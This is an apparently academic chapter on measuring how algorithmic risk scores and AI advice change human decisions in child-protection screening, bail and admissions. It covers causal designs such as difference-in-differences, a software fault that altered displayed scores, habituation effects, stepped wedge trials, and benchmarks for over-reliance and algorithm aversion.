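This comparison assumes that whatever else happened in the county affected decisions about both groups equally. Rittenhouse and colleagues worry about two developments in particular, a 2014 amendment that widened Pennsylvania's definition of child abuse and the opioid crisis, which mainly affected White communities. They control for the type of allegation and the type of reporter, and find that the two groups' screening rates followed similar trends before the launch.

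A stronger check is possible for removals from home. State law requires the county to investigate every referral of one type, which covers allegations of abuse, so the tool isn't used to screen those referrals. If some other policy had reduced racial disparities in removals, it should have done so among these referrals too. Using them as a comparison group gave results similar to the main analysis, in which the gap in removals within three months narrowed by about 1.7 points. The check can't be used for screening decisions, because the county investigated all of these referrals both before and after the tool was introduced.

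The changes in screening were concentrated among the highest scores, which Allegheny's tool handles differently. In the version Rittenhouse and colleagues describe, when a family with a child aged 16 or under scores above 17, the worker sees a high-risk notice instead of the number and needs a supervisor's approval to screen the case out. The rollout therefore identifies the provision effect of the scores, the notice and the approval rule together. A county that shows only the number might see much less change, and counties differ in other ways as well. Eiermann (2024) studied more than a million maltreatment investigations in 121 American counties and found that the effects of adopting risk models varied between them.

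### Wrong scores on the screen

A fault in Allegheny's software let researchers study the displayed score separately from the rest of the tool. For some time after the launch, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs. Some of the scores workers saw therefore differed from the ones the model should have produced, although most were equal or close. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and analysed 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, a period that includes the months before the launch.

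A researcher who has both the displayed score and the correct score for each case can make two comparisons, but only one measures the effect of advice.

| Held the same | Allowed to differ | What the comparison measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score | Displayed score | The effect of what appeared on the screen | Among cases that should have had a "mandatory screen-in" label, workers screened in about the same share whatever score they saw |
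| Displayed score | Correct score | What workers knew from other sources | For displayed scores of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others |

The first comparison estimates algorithmic sensitivity, as the admissions experiment did, and the result is close to zero. Workers were as likely to screen in a case when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low as when the label appeared correctly.

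The second comparison produced the better-known finding that workers overrode the tool more often when it was wrong. The early version of the tool put the mandatory label on cases with a placement score of 18 or more, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to screen them out. They still screened out 34% of the cases with this label, and 43% of those that had it only because of the fault. Since the 34% includes the wrongly labelled cases, the gap between correctly and wrongly labelled cases must be somewhat larger than 9 points. This shows that workers had other useful information, but it doesn't show how the label affected their decisions, because every case in the comparison had the label.

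The near-zero sensitivity is hard to reconcile with the 13-point rise in screening when the tool was introduced. Perhaps having a score, whatever its value, led workers to examine the records of serious cases more carefully. Alternatively, the error may not have been as good as random.

For the first comparison to be valid, cases with the same correct score must be alike whether or not the fault affected them. They may not be, because the fault set inputs to zero and so could affect only families whose true values were not already zero. For example, two families might both have a correct score of 19, one because of a long history with child welfare and the other because of many smaller factors. If the fault erases the first family's history, its displayed score might drop to 8 while the second family's stays at 19. Workers could still see the correct history in the county's data system, and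 might have screened in the first family more readily even if both displayed scores had been 19. This would offset any tendency to follow the lower score, making it look as if the score had no effect.

De-Arteaga and colleagues can't check how workers treated these two kinds of family before the tool existed, because they can't reproduce the fault in older data to identify which cases it would have affected. A researcher could still take cases with the same correct score and compare their allegations, reporters and number of earlier referrals. If the cases badly affected by the fault had many more earlier referrals, comparing workers' decisions about the two kinds of family would be unreliable.

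The "correct" score also has a weakness, because the researchers calculated it after the screening decisions. Records change as a case develops, including, sometimes, who is listed as the perpetrator. If an investigation adds information that raises the recalculated score, the tool will seem to have underestimated the risk in cases that workers screened in, and the workers will seem to have spotted errors that didn't exist at the time. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the faulty zeros. That seems likely, but comparing only cases whose records stayed the same would settle the question.

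Even if the fault had affected scores at random, the effect of the faulty scores might differ from that of ordinary scores. Workers may ignore a score of 8 because it looks wrong beside a file full of past investigations, and they might respond more to an 8 that fits the file.

Human errors may be closer to random. Albright cites a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who used errors in calculating sentencing guidelines and found that wrongly high or low recommendations changed the sentences judges gave. An arithmetic error can occur whatever the defendant's history, although complicated cases probably produce more of them.

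### Mornings and afternoons in a western county

A large county in the western United States introduced a child-protection score in December 2021, but its case management system could display the score only in morning meetings. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this limit to estimate the effect of having the score available. In each meeting, a facilitator and up to three caseworkers had an hour to discuss up to four referrals. They could screen a referral out, send it to an informal assessment, or open a formal investigation. The score ran from 1 to 20 and came with a colour and one of five risk categories. It predicted removal from home within two years and took no account of the current allegation.

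The obvious design is difference-in-differences. Morning and afternoon teams may always have decided differently, but the gap between them before the launch would show by how much. The paper's abstract says that it uses this design, but its discussion of limitations says that this was impossible because the timestamps were too unreliable to distinguish morning meetings from afternoon ones throughout the period. The published tables therefore contain an estimate for "tool available" but no separate estimate for mornings. That estimate is adjusted for the supervisor, the date and the characteristics of the referral, and depends on the assumption that no other difference between the sessions matters.

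After the launch, teams screened in 48% of referrals in the morning and 37% in the afternoon. The average risk score was 11 in both, although the mix of risk categories and some types of reporter differed by more than chance would explain. The sessions also weren't independent, because a team that ran out of time on a quieter day could leave its remaining referrals for an afternoon team or for the next day. If teams left certain kinds of referral until last, afternoon teams would receive more of them.

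Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score slightly reduced investigations for low-risk referrals, although the 11-point gap, taken at face value, would mean a large increase. The table shows their estimates for availability from the fully adjusted model. Each estimate is the sum of the general term and the category's own term. The informal and formal columns don't add up exactly to the first column because of rounding and small differences in the samples.

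| Risk category | Change in screening in, in points | Change in informal assessments | Change in formal investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | −4.9 | +1.2 |
| Low | −4.0 | −6.5 | +2.5 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| High | +4.8 | −2.6 | +7.1 |
| Very high | +1.6 | −1.6 | +3.0 |

The fall in screening for very-low-risk referrals has a standard error of 2.3 points, so it isn't statistically significant, though it was in models with fewer adjustments. The abstract reports that effects didn't extend to higher-risk referrals, but the change for high-risk referrals was 8.5 points more positive than for very-low-risk ones (standard error 3.2). The published figures aren't enough to calculate a standard error for the +4.8. A rise among high-risk referrals would be closer to the result in Northampton County, where Baron and colleagues found the largest changes among the children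 at highest risk.

The table doesn't support another claim in the abstract, that the score moved cases towards the less intrusive assessment. For low-risk referrals, informal assessments fell and formal investigations rose. The claim fits an unadjusted comparison between meetings where the team used the score and meetings where it didn't. For low-risk referrals, meetings that used the score had 16 points fewer formal investigations and 2 points more informal assessments. With all the adjustments, they had only 1 point fewer formal investigations and 8 points fewer informal assessments. Facilitators chose whether to consult the score, so this comparison has the same flaw as comparing hearings where a judge did and didn't open the printout.

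Haim and Vaithianathan also used the boundaries between colours as cut-offs. The model's underlying probability, which the teams never saw, is continuous, so referrals on either side of a boundary can be closer to each other than Kentucky's 13s and 14s. Crossing from "high" to "very high", where the display turns from orange to red, raised both screening in and formal investigations. Crossing from "very low" to "low" unexpectedly reduced screening in, and most other boundaries showed no effect. With four boundaries and two outcomes, one or two of these results could be due to chance. The displayed number can also change at a boundary, so the design doesn't isolate the effect of the colour.

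Reliable meeting times from before the launch would improve this study more than any further adjustment. Suppose morning teams had screened in 52% of referrals before the launch and afternoon teams 37%. The estimated effect would then be (48 − 52) − (37 − 37), a fall of 4 percentage points. If morning teams had screened in 45% before the launch, the same calculation would give a rise of 3 points.

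## Checking whether advice on one case changes decisions on others

One judge decided all 1,891 cases in the Dane County data, which makes the assumption of no interference between cases doubtful. A judge may take weeks to learn what the scores mean, or may read them carefully at first and later stop. A bad recommendation may make the judge less willing to use the tool. A judge who wants to treat similar cases alike may also ignore a printout that comes with only half of them.

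If any of this happens, D(1) no longer refers to a single decision. The judge might override the recommendation if the case came with the first printout of the trial, but follow it if the same case came with the five-hundredth.

### Reactions to earlier advice

Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, had 88 people play 50 rounds of rock–paper–scissors in a laboratory with an algorithm's help. In each round, players chose a move, saw the algorithm's recommendation, made a final choice and learned the result. When players had gone along with the advice, they rejected the next recommendation 21% of the time after a win and 33% of the time after a loss. The result of a single round is largely luck, so this difference is fairly good evidence that one piece of advice affects the response to the next.

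These players always found out whether the advice had been good. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this feedback matters. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely 67% of the time on an assistant that was always right and 21% of the time on one that was always wrong. Without feedback, the right assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%.

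Admissions officers never learn whether a score was right, so they are less likely to lose trust in the tool because of its errors. They might still lose trust in advice that looks absurd. Jones and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people adjusted to a human adviser without feedback, for instance when the adviser was much less accurate than they were. Officers can also learn how a tool works, tire of it or want to be consistent without feedback.

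### Three models of a judge's responsiveness

*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Lydia Liu, expresses these concerns as simple models of the judge's responsiveness, J, which is the probability that the judge follows a recommendation that differs from the decision they would have made alone. In the models' simplest form, J starts at a baseline b and changes at a rate a with what the judge has seen in earlier cases.

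| Model | Responsiveness | Estimate from a trial that shows advice in half of cases, compared with full adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment exposure | J = b + a × share of earlier cases with advice | Too small |
| Capacity constraint | J = b − a × share of earlier cases with a visible high-risk flag | Too large |
| Low trust | J = b − a × share of earlier cases with visible advice that proved wrong | Too large |

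In the second model, an official can't act on every warning and so heeds each one less as warnings accumulate. Raji and Liu acknowledge that the evidence for this is mixed, since some studies suggest that people under pressure rely on algorithms more. The third model applies only when the decision-maker sees the outcome of one case before deciding the next, which often doesn't happen in bail decisions.

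Suppose the judge and the tool would disagree in 30% of cases, and the effect of the advice is the resulting rise in agreement. In the exposure model with b = 0.2 and a = 0.4, a trial that shows the advice in half of cases gives J = 0.4 and an effect of 12 percentage points. Full adoption gives J = 0.6 and an effect of 18 points. In the capacity model, let b = 0.6 and a = 0.4, and suppose the tool flags half of all cases as high risk. The judge sees flags in a quarter of cases during the trial, so J is 0.5 and the effect is 15 points. Full adoption doubles the number of flags the judge sees, which lowers J to 0.4 and the effect to 12 points.

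In Dane County, the judge and the tool disagreed in 30.1% of cases without the printout, and the printout raised agreement by 5.6 points. If the exposure model held there, full adoption could raise agreement by anywhere from 5.6 points, if exposure made no difference (a = 0), to 11.2 points, if responsiveness depended entirely on exposure (b = 0). The trial can't narrow this range much, because the judge's exposure stayed close to half throughout.

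Responsiveness may also change abruptly. In another version of the exposure model, the judge follows every recommendation once the share of earlier cases with advice exceeds a threshold, and ignores them all below it. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the judge hears 1,000 cases, in 300 of which the judge and the tool would disagree. If a trial provides advice in half of the cases, it will measure practically no effect, because the share may exceed 60% by chance in the first few hearings but soon settles near 50%. If the court then adopts the tool for every case, essentially all 300 decisions change. With a threshold of 40%, the same trial would have correctly estimated the effect of adopting the tool for every case.

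The trial's estimate is still correct for a court that plans to show the advice in a random half of its cases, but few courts would want to do that.

Raji and Liu also ran simulations on the Dane County data, using the real decisions as the defaults of several invented judges. Changing how they divided the cases with printouts among these judges changed the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The tenfold figure deserves little weight, because the data include only 154 non-white women. The simulations are built on the assumption that judges respond this way, so they can't show that real judges do.

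### The spillover test in Dane County

Imai and colleagues checked whether printouts affected later decisions. The judge heard the cases on 274 dates, about seven cases per date. For each case, the researchers calculated the share of cases on the previous hearing date that came with a printout. They then tested whether this share predicted the judge's decision, after accounting for whether the case itself had a printout. To see how strong a relationship could arise by chance, they used a computer to randomly redraw, many times, which earlier cases had printouts. The relationship in the actual data was no stronger than chance could easily produce (p = 0.71).

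Imai and colleagues advise caution because the test could reliably detect only a large spillover. In simulations, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a spillover when the odds of a harsher decision were 2.7 times as high after a date when every case had a printout as after a date when none did. An effect of that size would raise a cash bail rate of 25% to about 48%.

Raji and Liu raise a more basic objection, that the previous hearing date hardly matters if the judge responds to the overall share of cases with advice. After 100 hearing dates, or about 690 cases, adding printouts to seven cases that lacked them changes the running share by only one percentage point. The test can therefore detect a short-lived reaction to the previous date's printouts, but not a habit the judge has formed over the whole trial.

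It also tests for a general shift towards harsher or more lenient decisions. If recent printouts made the judge follow recommendations more closely, the resulting rises and falls in cash bail could cancel out, as they mostly did in the overall rate. A better test would measure whether the judge's decision agreed with the recommendation, and include only cases where the judge saw the printout.

Comparing the printout's effect early and late in the trial would be another useful check. A change might mean that the judge was learning or losing interest, or that the cases had changed. A steady effect would not rule out the exposure model, because the share of cases with printouts was also steady.

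### Four effects instead of one

Wang and Baiocchi include the history of advice in their definition of each effect. The idea comes from *Minimax designs for causal effects in temporal experiments with treatment habituation* (2019), by Basse, Ding and Toulis, which separates the effect of a single exposure from the effect of repetition. In its example, monthly energy reports cut households' consumption at first but had a much smaller effect after a few more reports.

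Let Dₜ(all, 1) be the decision an official would make on case t after seeing advice on every earlier case and on this one. Dₜ(none, 1) is the decision with advice on this case but none before it. Replacing the 1 with a 0 means the official gets no advice on this case. The example in the table covers caseworkers' 50th referrals in cases where the tool recommends an investigation. They would investigate 40% of these referrals if they had never seen the tool, 55% if they were seeing it for the first time, 48% if they had always had it, and 35% if they had had it for every earlier referral but not for this one.

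| Effect | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | E[Dₜ(all, 1) − Dₜ(none, 0)] | 48 − 40 = +8 points |
| Immediate | E[Dₜ(none, 1) − Dₜ(none, 0)] | 55 − 40 = +15 points |
| Habituation | E[Dₜ(all, 1) − Dₜ(none, 1)] | 48 − 55 = −7 points |
| Skilling | E[Dₜ(all, 0) − Dₜ(none, 0)] | 35 − 40 = −5 points |

The global effect is the provision effect under full adoption. It always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, because Dₜ(none, 1) cancels when you add the two. Here, the global effect is 15 − 7 = 8.

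This sum can also help explain a change over time. On the first referral there is no history, so the global and immediate effects are the same. Suppose both are 15 points, and the global effect falls to 8 by the 50th referral. If the immediate effect is still 15 by then, repeated exposure accounts for the whole fall. If it is 10, repeated exposure accounts for 2 of the 7 points, and the other 5 come from something else, such as growing experience or a different mix of families.

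### Using decisions instead of outcomes

Wang and Baiocchi define the four effects on outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers. The table applies the same definitions to the decision itself, so they also work in admissions.

The identification argument carries over. If a researcher randomises each official's whole sequence of cases with and without advice, the sequence is independent of the official's potential decisions. The global effect is then a difference between two observable averages:

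E[Dₜ(all, 1) − Dₜ(none, 0)] = E[Dₜ | advice on all t cases] − E[Dₜ | advice on none of them].

The researcher can obtain the other three effects in the same way, using officials with the corresponding histories. Wang and Baiocchi also need to assume that advice affects the outcome only through the decision, but a researcher who measures the decision itself doesn't need this assumption.

The method still assumes that advice given to colleagues does not affect an official's decisions, and that advice the official has yet to receive does not either. The second assumption could fail if an office announces that a tool will arrive next month and staff start preparing for it. The method also assumes that managers do not send harder cases to the people who have the tool.

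Effects on decisions are harder to interpret than effects on outcomes. A positive global effect on patients' health is an improvement, but a positive global effect on investigations is only an increase in investigations, which could be good or bad. Wang and Baiocchi interpret a negative skilling effect on outcomes as deskilling, meaning that people have become worse at deciding alone. The 5-point fall in the example could be deskilling, or caseworkers could have learned from the tool which families don't need investigating.

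Decisions can nevertheless show why a tool's initial benefit shrinks with repeated use, which outcomes alone cannot. Wang and Baiocchi point out that officials may have started to follow the tool too readily or to ignore it, and suggest interviews to find out which. Agreement with the tool's recommendations would also distinguish the two, rising if officials follow it too readily and falling if they ignore it.

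### Choosing what to randomise

| What the researcher randomises | What the design identifies | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases come with advice | The effect of advice on one case for someone who sees it on a given share of the others | May be a poor guide to full adoption |
| Which decision-makers have the tool | The global effect | Needs many decision-makers, and can't separate habituation from the immediate effect |
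| Each decision-maker's share of cases with advice, then the cases | The effect at each share | Needs several decision-makers at each share |
| When each decision-maker starts or stops using the tool | All four effects | Leaves few decision-makers for each comparison |

Randomising cases gives precise estimates because it allows a comparison of each official's decisions with and without advice. Suppose 20 caseworkers each handle 100 referrals and investigate about half on average, and their individual rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Randomising which referrals come with advice gives a standard error of about 2.2 points. Giving advice to ten randomly chosen caseworkers instead gives a standard error of about 5 points, because one group may happen to include stricter people. This second design would need about 100 caseworkers to be as precise as the first.

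In their worked example, Raji and Liu compare one judge who always sees the advice with another who never does. The comparison recovers the effect of full adoption only because they assume the judges are otherwise identical. With two real judges, any difference in strictness would look like an effect of the advice.

Randomising the share of cases with advice combines some advantages of both approaches. A court system could randomly assign judges to see advice in 25%, 50% or 75% of their cases, then compare each judge's decisions with and without it. If every judge had a 60% threshold, the effect would appear only in the 75% group. Raji and Liu note that economists already use such designs, for instance to study job-seekers who compete for the same vacancies, but that they are rare in research on algorithmic advice.

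Wang and Baiocchi propose the last design in the table, which they call a stepped double wedge. Some officials have the tool throughout, some never have it, and others start or stop using it partway through. With T periods, the design requires at least 2T people: one who always has the tool, one who never does, one for each possible starting date, and one for each possible stopping date.

They also derive the group sizes that limit the worst-case error. For 100 officials and five periods, their formula assigns roughly 12 to have the tool throughout, 15 never to have it, 42 to start partway through and 30 to stop. In the fifth period, a researcher would estimate the global effect by comparing the 12 who have always had the tool with the 15 who never have, and the habituation effect by comparing the same 12 with about 12 others who have just started.

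If each official makes one yes-or-no decision per period and says yes about half the time, the standard error of the global effect in the last period is about 19 percentage points. It would be 10 percentage points if half of the 100 officials had the tool throughout and half never did. Treating a month of cases as one period would reduce the error, but the immediate effect would then include everything officials learn during their first month with the tool.

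A biased estimate can therefore be closer to the truth than an unbiased one. Wang and Baiocchi simulated officials who follow the tool more as they see more of it, and compared the total error of the double wedge with that of randomising cases. When full exposure raised the probability of following the advice by 20 points, the double wedge had the smaller error with more than about 175 decision-makers. It needed about 833 when the rise was 10 points and 3,678 when it was 5. These figures are for estimates of accuracy, so the thresholds for effects on decisions would differ. Even in a small trial, randomising cases can't separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects without further assumptions about how people behave.

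Most trials are smaller than any of these thresholds. The 274 trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed had a median of 89 decision-makers, who made a median of 28 decisions each. In every trial, at least some participants saw advice more than once, but only 51 trials (19%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated exposure or persisted after the advice stopped. An AI tool searched for and screened the trials, and one of the researchers corrected the data it extracted, so the count may be slightly off.

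In 65 of the trials, each person worked for a time with the tool and for a time without it, in random order. The skilling effect can distort comparisons between the two conditions. In the caseworker example, people who had the tool first would investigate 48% of referrals with it and 35% afterwards without it. Comparing these rates would give an effect of 13 points, but the global effect is 8.

None of these designs deals with influence between colleagues. Doctors may pass on their opinion of a tool. If the tool recommends intensive care for one doctor's patients, there may also be fewer beds for another's. Wang and Baiocchi suggest randomising whole hospitals or offices in such settings. A trial with 20 offices then has only 20 units to compare, even if each office employs 50 caseworkers.

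## Deciding whether an effect shows over-reliance or algorithm aversion

Suppose a trial avoids all these problems and finds that a more favourable score raises an official's acceptance rate by 10 percentage points. A critic of the tool might call this over-reliance, while its developer might complain that officials hardly use it. The trial can't settle this disagreement because it measures how much the score changed decisions, not how much it should have changed them.

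Over-reliance means giving advice more weight than a stated benchmark justifies. "Algorithm aversion" can mean either giving advice less weight because an algorithm produced it or giving it less weight than a benchmark justifies. Someone can be averse in one sense and not the other, so it matters which one a study measured.

### How much weight a noisy score deserves

Suppose an official reads an application and rates the applicant's academic promise at 6 on a ten-point scale. Such readings are imperfect, so the official's belief about the true figure is a bell curve centred on 6 with a variance of 1, which means that the reading is typically off by about a point. A score then arrives. It equals the true figure plus random noise with a variance of 3, and the noise has nothing to do with the official's own error. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of new evidence,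 gives

new judgment = 6 + w × (score − 6),

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance) = 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25.

A score of 8 should raise the official's judgment to 6.5, and a score of 6 should leave it unchanged. A two-point gap between scores should move the judgment by 2w, which is half a point here. The shift would be two points if the score had no noise, and almost zero if the score were nearly all noise.

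The score may change the official's judgment without changing the decision. If the official accepts everyone rated 6.3 or higher, this applicant gets in with a score of 8 but not with a score of 6. Most applicants are further from the threshold, so half a point makes no difference to them. If half a point changes the decision for 20% of applicants in one office and 1% in another, the same rational weight produces an effect of 20 percentage points in the first office and 1 percentage point in the second. A very small effect on decisions can therefore be compatible with giving the score its proper weight.

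Suppose the 8 and the 6 come from two equally accurate models, and a coin flip determines which one the official sees. The decision then depends on the coin flip, but the official has made no mistake, because they saw one informative score and gave it the right weight. If the office showed the average of the two scores instead, and the models' noise was independent, the average would have a noise variance of 1.5 and the right weight for it would be 0.4.

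Ignoring the score would protect the applicant from the coin, but at a price. If the official gives the score a weight of v, the average squared error of the final judgment is

(1 − v)² × 1 + v² × 3.

This is 1 when the official ignores the score, 0.75 at the right weight of 0.25, and 1 again at a weight of 0.5. Giving a score twice the right weight is exactly as bad as ignoring it, whatever the two variances are. A sensitivity near zero, like the one in the admissions experiment, is therefore reassuring if the concern is arbitrariness, but it may mean that officers ignored useful information.

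It may also mean that the score added no information. Suppose the score is the official's own reading of the file plus extra noise with a variance of 2. Its total error still has a variance of 3, but it deserves no weight, because the official already has all the information in it. The formula for w no longer applies, since the score's error includes the official's error. Something like this can happen whenever a model and an official work from the same application form.

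### The missing noise variance

Calculating w requires the noise variance, which is the average squared gap between the score and the truth. A university can't calculate this because it has no ground truth for academic promise. It can check how well the score predicts past admissions, but that only measures how well the score forecasts officers' decisions. The prior variance has the same problem, because it depends on how far the official's own readings are from the truth.

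A second model's scores can set an upper limit on the right weight. If the two models add independent noise of equal variance, the gap between their scores has twice that variance. A gap with a variance of 4 means that each score has a noise variance of at least 2, so the official in the example should give either score a weight of at most 1/(1 + 2), or a third. The right weight could be much lower, because errors that both models share don't show up in the gap. A researcher who assumed the prior variance could thus sometimes show that officials gave a score too much weight, but never that they gave it too little.

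Officials don't usually know the noise variance either. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, point out that Bayes' rule then has no single answer, because the right response depends on how the person thinks the advice was generated. They had 377 people judge from photographs whether someone was over 21. In each of 160 rounds, participants stated a probability, saw an AI recommendation of "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could then revise it.

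On average, participants moved 7 percentage points towards the recommendation. They moved furthest when the AI contradicted a view they were almost sure of, and less when they had been undecided. For advice of known quality, Bayes' rule gives roughly the opposite pattern. If the AI says "over 21" three times as often for people who are over 21 as for people who aren't, a belief of 50% should rise by 25 points, to 75%, but a belief of 5% should rise by only 9 points, to 14%.

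Someone who knows nothing about an AI could perhaps defend this, for example by taking a flat contradiction as a sign that they had misread the photograph. But the researchers had told about half of the participants how often the AI was right and how often it gave each recommendation for each age group, so the defence is weaker for them. These participants' beliefs showed the same pattern.

Because w is hard to determine, researchers have looked for benchmarks that require less information or fit a particular kind of experiment.

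| Benchmark | What a departure from it shows | Correct answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| The same advice with a human label | People respond to the source of the advice | None |
| Advice that carries no information | People respond to something they would ignore if they understood it | None, if the researcher built the advice that way |
| The best possible use of the human's and the AI's answers | How much accuracy people lost, and why | One for every case |
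| The better strategy for a kind of case | People defer when they would do better alone, or the reverse | Enough similar cases to compare accuracy |

### The same advice under two labels

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) popularized the term "algorithm aversion". In three of its five studies, participants played admissions officers and forecast how well real business students had done. The task had correct answers because the researchers defined success as an equal mix of grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the student's first employer, and later promotions and pay rises. Participants then chose whether a bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own.

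The model was more accurate than the participants. In the first study, its forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and theirs by 27, so choosing the model was worth about 40 cents more. But people who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even though 83% of those who watched both the model and a human forecast saw the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues could call rejecting the model a mistake because they knew how the students had actually performed.

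Later writers often cited these studies as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, object that participants who had not seen the model perform usually chose it. They also argue that a choice between a model's forecast and one's own mixes distrust of algorithms with overconfidence in oneself, since people discount advice from other people too. Overconfidence doesn't explain all the results, because participants in one of the 2015 studies chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, and seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it.

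To separate the two explanations, Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and changed only its label. They measured the response with a common formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds and guessed again. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then 152 moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45. That was the average among people who believed the advice came from an algorithm. Among those who believed it came from other people, the average was 0.30, equivalent to moving from 143 to 149. Both labels were truthful, because the advice was an average of earlier participants' guesses. People also gave more weight to advice labelled as algorithmic when they forecast song rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and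 romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected algorithm aversion.

The weight of advice plays the same role as w, and a weight of 0.45 was too low. If a stranger's guess is as good as one's own and the errors are independent, the two variances are equal and the ideal weight on the stranger's guess is 0.5. Averaging n such guesses divides the noise variance by n, which raises the ideal weight to n/(n + 1). The advice here was the average of 415 guesses. People make some of the same errors, so the ideal weight was below 415/416, but it was surely above one half, and the advice was within a pound of the man's true weight. Participants with the algorithm label therefore relied too little on algorithmic advice, even though they preferred it to human advice.

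The difference between the labels isn't necessarily an error. A weight of 0.45 is right for someone who thinks the advice has 1.2 times the variance of their own guess, and 0.30 is right if they think it has 2.3 times the variance. People who expect algorithms to be better at this sort of task should give more weight to advice labeled as algorithmic. The experiment identifies a preference between sources, and whether that preference is justified depends on how accurate such sources usually are.

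The measure requires an initial estimate and becomes unstable when that estimate is close to the advice. A person who goes from 162 to 165 after advice of 163 has a weight of 3, which Logg and colleagues would reduce to 1. An average weight of 0.45 could mean that everyone moved 45% of the way to the advice, or that 45% of people adopted it completely and the rest ignored it. A yes-or-no decision has no intermediate values, so the natural substitute for the measure is the difference in decisions between the two labels.

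An admissions office could run this kind of experiment without knowing who deserves a place. If its score averaged several readers' ratings, the office could truthfully describe the same number as the readers' average or as an algorithm's output, and compare acceptance rates under the two descriptions.

More recent evidence doesn't suggest a general aversion. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, asked 349 people whether answers to economics questions were correct, and attributed identical answers to economists, AI chatbots or nobody. Participants showed no significant preference for the economists. But this null result is fairly imprecise, because an equivalence test on the more mathematical questions ruled out only differences larger than 15 percentage points (0.75 of an answer out of five).

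Antoniou also offers a useful way to split a source preference into two parts. With w as the weight that the evaluator gives to what the answer says, the advantage of the human label is

(1 − w) × (believed quality of humans − believed quality of algorithms) + extra dislike of algorithms.

Suppose someone believes that economists are 2 points better than chatbots on a quality scale. This belief adds 1.5 points to the economists' rating when the answer is hard to judge and w is 0.25, but only half a point when the answer is easy to check and w is 0.75. Simple dislike of chatbots would have the same effect in both cases. So if an aversion shrinks when people can judge the content for themselves, it probably comes from beliefs about quality, and those beliefs may be true.

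Comparisons that don't use identical advice are harder to interpret. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed an AI adviser 83% of the time and a human adviser 65% of the time. But the advisers wrote their own arguments in conversation, so the AI may have argued better. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses a stronger design to compare cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants identify aircraft with advice that they believe comes from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers vary whether the advice is right, so they can measure both a preference for one source and how much that preference reduces accuracy.

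### Responding to a cue that carries no information

If advice carries no information, its noise variance is effectively infinite and w is zero. A person who knows this and still responds to the advice is relying on it too much. A researcher can create such advice without knowing the correct answer to any case, for example by drawing a number at random.

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* contains a cue like this. Each of 240 participants looked at 16 listings and decided, with advice from an AI, whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Some participants also saw two partial assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI's overall advice was right 75% of the time whether the partial assessments agreed or conflicted. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the advice was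 correct.

Participants treated it as confirmation anyway. On listings where the partial assessments agreed, showing them led people to follow right advice 80% of the time instead of 71%, and wrong advice 75% of the time instead of 63%. Since three quarters of the advice was right, people followed the advice about 10 percentage points more often overall. On listings where the assessments conflicted, showing them made almost no difference.

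This response was excessive only by the standard of someone who knew how the researchers had chosen the listings. The participants didn't know this and got no feedback that would have taught them. Outside the experiment, agreement between two assessments is often a good sign, although less so when both come from the same model, as they did here. Similarly, Allegheny's hotline workers would not have been foolish to respond to a score that a software fault had corrupted if they had no way to recognise the fault.

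The response also raised accuracy by about 4 points on the listings where the assessments agreed, because participants had been following the AI less than its 75% record justified. Someone can overreact to a cue while underusing the advice it accompanies, and here the two mistakes partly cancelled out.

The same benchmark applies to Kentucky's recommendations, which followed from risk levels by a known rule. Judges who already knew an arrestee's risk level should not have changed their decisions because of the recommendation. If they did, they either made a mistake or had some reason to comply unrelated to information.

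### The best use of two opinions

When the correct answers are available, a researcher can ask how well people could have done with the advice they had. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, start by defining a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI:

reliance level = P(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer).

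The reliance level can be computed without correct answers if the person's own answer is on record. If it isn't, a randomised trial can sometimes provide an estimate. In Dane County, the printout reduced disagreement between the judge and the tool by 5.6 percentage points, from 30.1%. If no decision was contrarian, this gives a reliance level of about 19%.

Guo and colleagues judge whether a level of reliance is too high by comparing it with that of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. Suppose a person and an AI classify photographs of birds into two species and disagree about 100 of them. The AI is better with clear photographs and the person is better with blurred ones.

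| Photographs | Disagreements | AI right | Ideal choice | Right answers, ideal | Times the person follows the AI | Right answers, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 80% | Follow the AI | 48 | 50 | 42 |
| Blurred | 40 | 30% | Keep own answer | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 60% | | 76 | 70 | 62 |

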